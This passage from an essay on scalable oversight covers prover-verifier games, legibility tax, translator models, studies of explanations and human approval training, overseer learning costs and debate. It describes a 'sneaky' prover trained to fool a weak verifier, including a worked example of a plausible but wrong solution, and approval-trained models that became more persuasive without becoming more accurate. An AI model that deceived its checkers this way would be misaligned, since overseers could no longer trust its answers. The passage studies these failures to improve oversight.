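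The researchers then added a much weaker model, the verifier, and trained it to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the stronger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover had to produce correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role, wrong ones. In every round, the researchers trained the verifier on the latest sneaky solutions, so earlier methods of deception stopped working and the prover had to find new ones.

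People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems. But it improved only about half as much as it did when training rewarded right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

The sneaky prover also improved. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early deceptive solution gave 5 × 9 as 36, an error anyone can check. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the first uses the wrong number from the question, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would accept the solution. People became less accurate at judging the deceptive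 solutions as training went on, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The method depends on roughly the same things being difficult for a weak model and a person. That held well enough for school mathematics, where people already know every concept. But a small model may handle thousands of technical terms that a human overseer doesn't know, so a solution in an advanced field could pass the model's check and still be unreadable to the person. The training also needed problems with known answers.

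*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, called a translator, turns the solution into a form that is easy to check. This should preserve more of the solver's ability, but the overseer reads the translator's argument, which may differ from the one the solver used. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code differed in a similar way.

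Without such training, an explanation can raise confidence more than accuracy. In a study published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely an AI system's answers were to be right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy when they saw the system's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match how certain the model was.

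Training a model on human approval can make this worse. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained this way, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading questions and 18 points for programs. The models had become more persuasive without getting better at the tasks. A test of any explanation therefore has to include wrong answers, because a persuasive explanation makes people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

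### How much an overseer should learn

Learning a concept takes time but saves time on later steps that use it. Suppose an overseer needs an hour to learn a concept, and without learning it would spend three extra minutes on each step that uses it, looking up the definition and working through it. Learning the concept saves time overall if more than 20 steps use it. If the overseer can't check those steps at all without learning the concept, the hour may be worth spending even for a single step.

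The benefits of learning concepts often come late, because a step can use several concepts and the overseer must know all of them to check it. Suppose an argument depends on 20 unfamiliar concepts, each step uses three, and every combination of three is equally common. If each concept takes an hour to learn, the overseer can check only 11% of the steps after ten hours, 40% after 15 and 72% after 18. An overseer who judged the learning plan by its results halfway through might give up.

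Real arguments use some concepts far more often than others, so it makes sense to start with the common ones. But a rare concept can be essential. In the linear algebra proof, only one of the seven claims requires knowing what "nilpotent" means, but that claim connects the others to the conclusion.

An hour per concept is also optimistic. Matuschak points out that people forget most of what they read and mostly don't notice, so an overseer who studies all the terms in advance may have forgotten many of them by the time they're needed. He compares learning quantum computing to reading a book that starts in English and gradually changes to Spanish. He suggests that memory tools could help.

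Notes and a quiet room may matter most while someone is still learning. Reber and Kotovsky (1997), in *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving*, had people solve a puzzle twice while doing another task that took up working memory. On the first attempt, the more memory the other task used, the longer they took to solve the puzzle. On the second attempt, they solved it much more efficiently, and the other task no longer slowed them down. The study had people repeat a single puzzle, so practice might help less with a new argument that uses the same concepts.

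Debate could reduce the hours of teaching an overseer needs. If two AI systems narrow their dispute to one step, the overseer needs to learn only the three concepts in that step instead of all 20. But nobody knows which three until the debate is nearly over. And if the two debaters are the only available teachers, each has a reason to teach the concepts in the way that helps it win.
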